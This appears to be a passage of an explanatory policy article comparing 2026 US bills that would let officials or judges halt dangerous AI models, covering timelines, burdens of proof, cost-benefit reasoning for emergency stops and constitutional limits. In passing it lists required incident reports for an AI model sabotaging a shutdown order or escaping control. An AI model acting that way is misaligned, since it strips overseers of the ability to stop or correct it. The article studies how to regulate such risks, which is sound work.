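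*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. Developers would have to report four kinds of incident, three of which, including loss of control, do not require any harm. A high threshold for action makes it harder for officials to stop a model over a minor fault or a political grudge, but it might also leave them unable to order anything during a series of worrying incidents.

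Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the revision would let states keep AI laws that protect people better than the federal one, while the July bill would override many of them. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it would also expand incident reporting and require audits where AI systems help to build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

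The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would let the secretary of homeland security stop a model after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action*. Companies would have to report incidents that include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in economic damage, and a model sabotaging a shutdown order, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*.

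Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but the bill might not have covered that incident. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a draft bill that would give a judge the final decision. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that poses a foreseeable, imminent risk, with much the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. No other agency could suspend a model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. None of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in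 damage, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so Commerce would have to persuade the judge with a forecast of such harm.

In an outline published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for independent safety tests, with government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

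Of the current bills, the American AI Security Act comes closest to an approval regime. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it on 10 November. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before release, and could generally release it only after carrying out the agency's recommendations.

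Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and forbid them to release an advanced model if they refused. Because the ban applies to refusal, poor test results would not automatically keep a model off the market.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What they would have to show | Hearing |
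|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | After a provisional stop, if the developer asks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident | None in Broadband Breakfast's account |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of catastrophe | In court, before the stop |
| American AI Security Act | NSA, through its recommendations | Dangerous abilities found in a review | None in MeriTalk's account |
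| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody; the ban applies automatically | That the developer did not take part in testing | None before the ban |

A sixth proposal, the SAFE AI Act, exists only as an outline, which its three House sponsors announced on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). A proper comparison of its hearing rules requires the bill's text.

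None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and the Kill Switch Act was in the Homeland Security Committee. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January must start again in the next one. Democrats will then hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, which Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks is probably achievable. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 67 Senate votes and 290 House votes, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of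 any law uncertain.

### One dangerous model under three bills

Suppose a company released a model two months ago. An independent evaluator now finds that the model can give criminals the means to shut down hospital networks, which they could not get elsewhere, and that one attack could seriously injure more than 50 patients. The day of this finding is day 0.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator has 72 hours to refer the matter to Commerce. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem, but can skip this if the danger is too imminent. If the secretary takes a day to decide, a provisional order could stop the model on day 4.

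The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and Commerce has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. Commerce must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 44. The provisional order lapses on day 49, so Commerce has five days left to issue a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed. If Commerce misses that deadline, the company can switch the model back on, and Commerce cannot issue another provisional order on the same facts.

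Anthropic's draft also gives the evaluator 72 hours. If Commerce then takes a week to prepare its case and the judge takes two weeks to decide, the model stops on day 24. In an emergency, a judge might act within days, as federal courts sometimes do in other cases. Commerce would presumably have the burden of proof, since it would be asking for the order.

The Kill Switch Act works differently because the evaluator's finding is not an incident. Suppose criminals use the model on day 20 in an attack that causes $150 million in damage. If the company takes the full 15 days to report it and the department consults other officials for three more, the order comes on day 38. The company could also argue that its model did not engage in "unintended conduct", because criminals were giving the instructions.

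| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model stops | Day 4 | Day 24 | Day 38, after an attack |
| Burden of proof | On Commerce, after the stop | Probably on Commerce, before the stop | The department must at least identify an incident |
| If officials do nothing | Model stays on sale | Model stays on sale | Model stays on sale |

The last row is the same for all three. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the danger "for consideration", but the secretary does not have to answer.

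### When to stop a model before the hearing

Whether a regulator should stop a product before the hearing depends on how likely the regulator is to be right and how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the evaluator is right that the model is harmful, and a hearing takes 40 days. If officials wait, the expected harm is 30 percent of the daily harm, times 40. If they stop the model first, the expected cost is 70 percent of the daily cost of a mistaken stop, times 40. All the sums below are invented and in millions of dollars.

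| Daily harm if the model is dangerous | Daily cost of a mistaken stop | Expected harm from waiting | Expected cost of stopping first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 120 | 56 | Stop first |
| 10 | 10 | 120 | 280 | Hearing first |
| 50 | 10 | 600 | 280 | Stop first |
| 50 | 30 | 600 | 840 | Hearing first |

A daily harm of $50 million could mean a 1 percent chance each day of an attack that costs $5 billion. If officials are about 30 percent sure that a model is dangerous, they should stop it first if its daily harm would be more than about 2.3 times the daily cost of stopping a safe model. If they are only 10 percent sure, the harm would have to be more than nine times that cost.

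The length of the hearing doesn't affect that ratio, because both kinds of loss build up daily. But it does matter if a stop also causes a one-off loss, such as customers who never return. If a mistaken stop in the third row caused an extra loss of $300 million, stopping first would cost $490 million with a 40-day hearing, still less than the $600 million from waiting. With a 10-day hearing, waiting would cost $150 million and stopping first $280 million, so officials should hold the hearing first instead of issuing an emergency order.

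A narrower order can also change the answer. In the last row, suppose officials block only hacking-related requests from customers whose identities the company has not checked. If this prevents 80 percent of the harm at a tenth of the cost, the order saves 480 and costs 84. The FRONTIER Act allows such orders because it lets the secretary restrict particular users, uses or means of access.

The main objection to interim suspension is that the official who wants the order also estimates the risk. A secretary who dislikes a company, or fears blame for an attack, may estimate a 60 percent chance of harm when an outsider would estimate 10 percent. The bill's time limits reduce the damage from such a mistake, and the bill also requires the secretary to send each order to Congress within three days. But no judge could review a provisional order before the final one unless the company claimed that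 the law was unconstitutional.

### When the regulator runs out of time

De Mooy proposes five questions for judging any government review of AI models: which models it covers, how long it can last, who gets early access, how a developer can challenge a decision and what the public learns. She wants a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model. To delay release any longer, officials would have to cite a legal power and give their reasons.

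The American AI Security Act has a similar default. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer could release the model if the government did not finish in time.

This protects developers from officials who never decide, but it also benefits them when the agency is short of staff. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that the federal centre that tests AI models gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent leader. If an office like that had to review three complicated models in the same month, it might finish only one. Developers would also have less reason to support a larger budget for the office.

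The opposite default, which applies to new drugs, keeps a model off the market until officials approve it. A developer then has good reason to answer questions quickly, and a missed deadline does not expose the public to an unchecked model. But officials can block a model by doing nothing. American women waited years for Depo-Provera partly because the FDA took so long to appoint a panel, and Chinese regulators can leave a filing open without ever refusing it.

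A law can set different defaults for different models. If the tests had found nothing above a published threshold by the deadline, the developer could release the model. If the model had failed a test and the only dispute was whether its safeguards worked, the law could keep it off the market for another month, after which only a judge could extend the delay. Developers might object that officials would find a failure whenever they wanted more time. Requiring officials to show the developer the failed result and identify the threshold it crossed would make this harder.

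Officials hurrying to meet a deadline may approve a model they don't understand or refuse one to be safe. Funding for testers would help more than another deadline. De Mooy also wants consequences if the government fails to report on its reviews, such as a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general. If the failures continued, the programme would expire unless Congress renewed it.

Amodei's outline includes a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build an even more advanced one. A fixed wait requires no decision from an official, so a weak agency can't prolong it or waive it by accident. But it would delay harmless models as long as dangerous ones.

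### Published thresholds and paper hearings

De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether officials will review its model and what evidence they will use. The usual objection is that developers will train their models to pass the tests. Officials can reduce that risk by publishing the level of danger they will not accept while keeping the test questions secret. For example, they might announce that a model must not let a beginner take over a realistic copy of a hospital network, but not reveal how they built the copy.

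A published standard could also shorten disputes, as the FDA's rule on clinical trials did by letting the agency refuse pointless hearings. To get a hearing, a developer that disputed a failed test might have to submit a new test of the same model with the safeguards it planned to release. This would work less well for new dangers, where experts may disagree on what a good test looks like.

The bills differ on who should write the standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, each private evaluator would propose its own tests and methods for Commerce to approve. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that the government, not AI companies, must set binding standards. Private evaluators may adapt their tests faster than officials can rewrite a rule. But developers would choose which evaluator to hire and might prefer one with lenient tests. To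 prevent this, the bill would take away an evaluator's licence if a model it verified turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the evaluator had warned of the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

Most disputes about a model would concern test results, which experts can argue about in writing. The FRONTIER Act provides for an "expedited hearing" without specifying whether it is written or oral, and a 30-day limit rules out anything like the 1,000-day pesticide hearings. But a written hearing may not be enough when a dispute depends on whether a person is telling the truth. If officials accused a developer of hiding a failed test, as California accused Cruise of hiding part of a crash, they might need to question the engineers who ran it. Allowing witnesses when a party shows that written evidence is not enough, as ACUS recommended for pesticides, would work here too.

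Who decides may matter more to developers than the format of the hearing. Under the bill, the secretary makes the final decision on whether the secretary's own order was justified, even if a hearing officer conducts the hearing. De Mooy wants appeals to go to a different government authority. That would take longer to set up, but an official from another agency would have less reason to defend the order.

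### Private agreements and public petitions

De Mooy would require officials to choose one of five outcomes and give written reasons for it: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay to gather evidence, or a restriction under a named legal power. This would make it harder for a review to end in a private understanding, as Anthropic's talks with officials did in June.

The FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to publish final orders and decisions to lift an order, with sensitive details removed. Commerce would not have to publish anything if a developer agreed to changes after receiving notice but before any order, or if a provisional order lapsed. Congress would receive a copy of the provisional order.

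After the talks end, Commerce could publish the conditions the company accepted and the danger they address, much like the negotiation docket that ACUS wanted for pesticides. Officials may object that companies speak more openly in private and that details of a weakness help attackers, but both concerns apply mainly during the talks, and Commerce could leave out how to exploit the weakness. Making the conditions binding, as the European Commission can, would also let officials enforce them if the company later dropped a safeguard.

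None of this helps if officials never open a case. Public-interest groups waited 12 years for a final answer to their first petition on farm antibiotics, and a court eventually held that the FDA did not have to act. American courts can generally order an agency to take a delayed step only if a statute requires that step. Congress could give outsiders a right to submit evidence about a dangerous model and get a reasoned decision within, say, 60 days.

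Companies would object that rivals and campaigners could flood the agency with petitions. A law could require petitions to include new technical evidence and let officials reject weak ones in a paragraph. It could also limit the right to petition to people with relevant knowledge, such as licensed evaluators and state attorneys general. The agency would have to answer each petitioner but would not have to hold a long, trial-like hearing every time somebody disagreed with it.

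### What the Constitution allows

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking someone's property without "due process of law". Courts decide how much procedure this requires by weighing what the person stands to lose, how likely a mistake is, how much an extra procedure would help and how much it would burden the government. A suspension before a hearing can be lawful if the hearing follows promptly. In 1979 the Supreme Court accepted that New York could suspend a racehorse trainer before a hearing, but ruled against the state because it had not guaranteed him a prompt one afterwards.

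Nine years later, the Court let a banking regulator suspend a bank president who faced criminal charges, under a law that allowed up to 90 days between his request for a hearing and a decision. The FRONTIER Act's 30 days is well within that limit. But a grand jury had already found reason to charge the banker, which made a baseless suspension less likely. An evaluator's finding could give similar assurance about a model, although the bill would let the secretary act without one.

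Free speech is a less predictable limit. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but courts have not settled whether it protects a model's weights or its answers. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A law is more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge if it targets what a model can do, such as breaking into computers, than if it targets the opinions in its output.

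If a court treated releasing a model as speech, a licence would look like a system of censorship. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing law, holding that a censor must bear the burden of proof and go to court quickly, and that the court must decide promptly. Anthropic's draft would fit those requirements best, since a judge decides before the model is stopped. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on Commerce but could keep an ordinary challenge out of court for up to 45 days.

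Courts also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent risk only as one that is "present or impending", so a judge would decide whether that covers an attack expected in four months. Courts would give more weight to Commerce's technical judgments, because they could overturn a final order only if it were arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. Congress can leave less to the courts by defining a term precisely or expressly authorizing the agency to define it.

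In 2024 the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine someone for fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. The FRONTIER Act probably avoids this problem, since the attorney general would have to go to federal court to collect its fines of up to $10 million a day. A jury could then decide whether a company had disobeyed an order, but the company could not argue in that lawsuit that the order was invalid. The Kill Switch Act's fines, up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, would be more open to a jury-right challenge if the department tried to impose them itself. An order that only stops a model should not require a jury, because it is not a fine.

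### Writing AI rules without public comment

Some proposals for AI licensing would exempt the regulator from notice-and-comment requirements. Supporters want the regulator to move quickly because developers can release several new models in the months it takes to issue even a quick rule.

The exemption would change little for decisions about a single model, because those are adjudications and the agency does not have to invite public comments on them anyway. It would mainly affect the general rules on which models need a licence, which tests they must take and what counts as a pass. Outsiders can be especially useful when the agency writes these rules. A university researcher might point out that a week of cheap extra training would get a model around the proposed limit, or a hospital might explain that a restriction would disable the tools it uses to find its own weaknesses.

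The FRONTIER Act keeps notice-and-comment for all its rules and gives Commerce 180 days to write the most urgent ones. That is a tight schedule for a new office, especially if companies threaten to sue over every missing analysis. Existing law lets an agency skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read this exception narrowly, so a regulator that used it to create a whole licensing system could lose the whole system in one lawsuit.

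Congress could get most of the speed with a narrower exemption. It could write the first thresholds into the law and let the agency adjust them immediately through a temporary rule, taking comments while the rule is in force. The rule would expire after a year unless the agency had answered the comments and issued a permanent version. Officials may be less willing to change a rule they have announced, and companies would have to comply in the meantime with a rule nobody outside government had checked. Still, companies would know what the rule required and when it would end, which developers did not know about the framework officials showed them in August.
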